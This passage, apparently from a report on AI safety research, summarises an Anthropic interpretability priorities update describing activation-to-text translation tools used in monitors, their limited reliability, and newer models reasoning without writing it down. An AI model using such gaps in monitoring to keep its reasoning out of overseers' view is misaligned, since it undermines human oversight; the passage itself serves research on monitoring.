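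Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has proved more tractable. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in monitors for its working systems, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves auditors less to learn from outputs alone.
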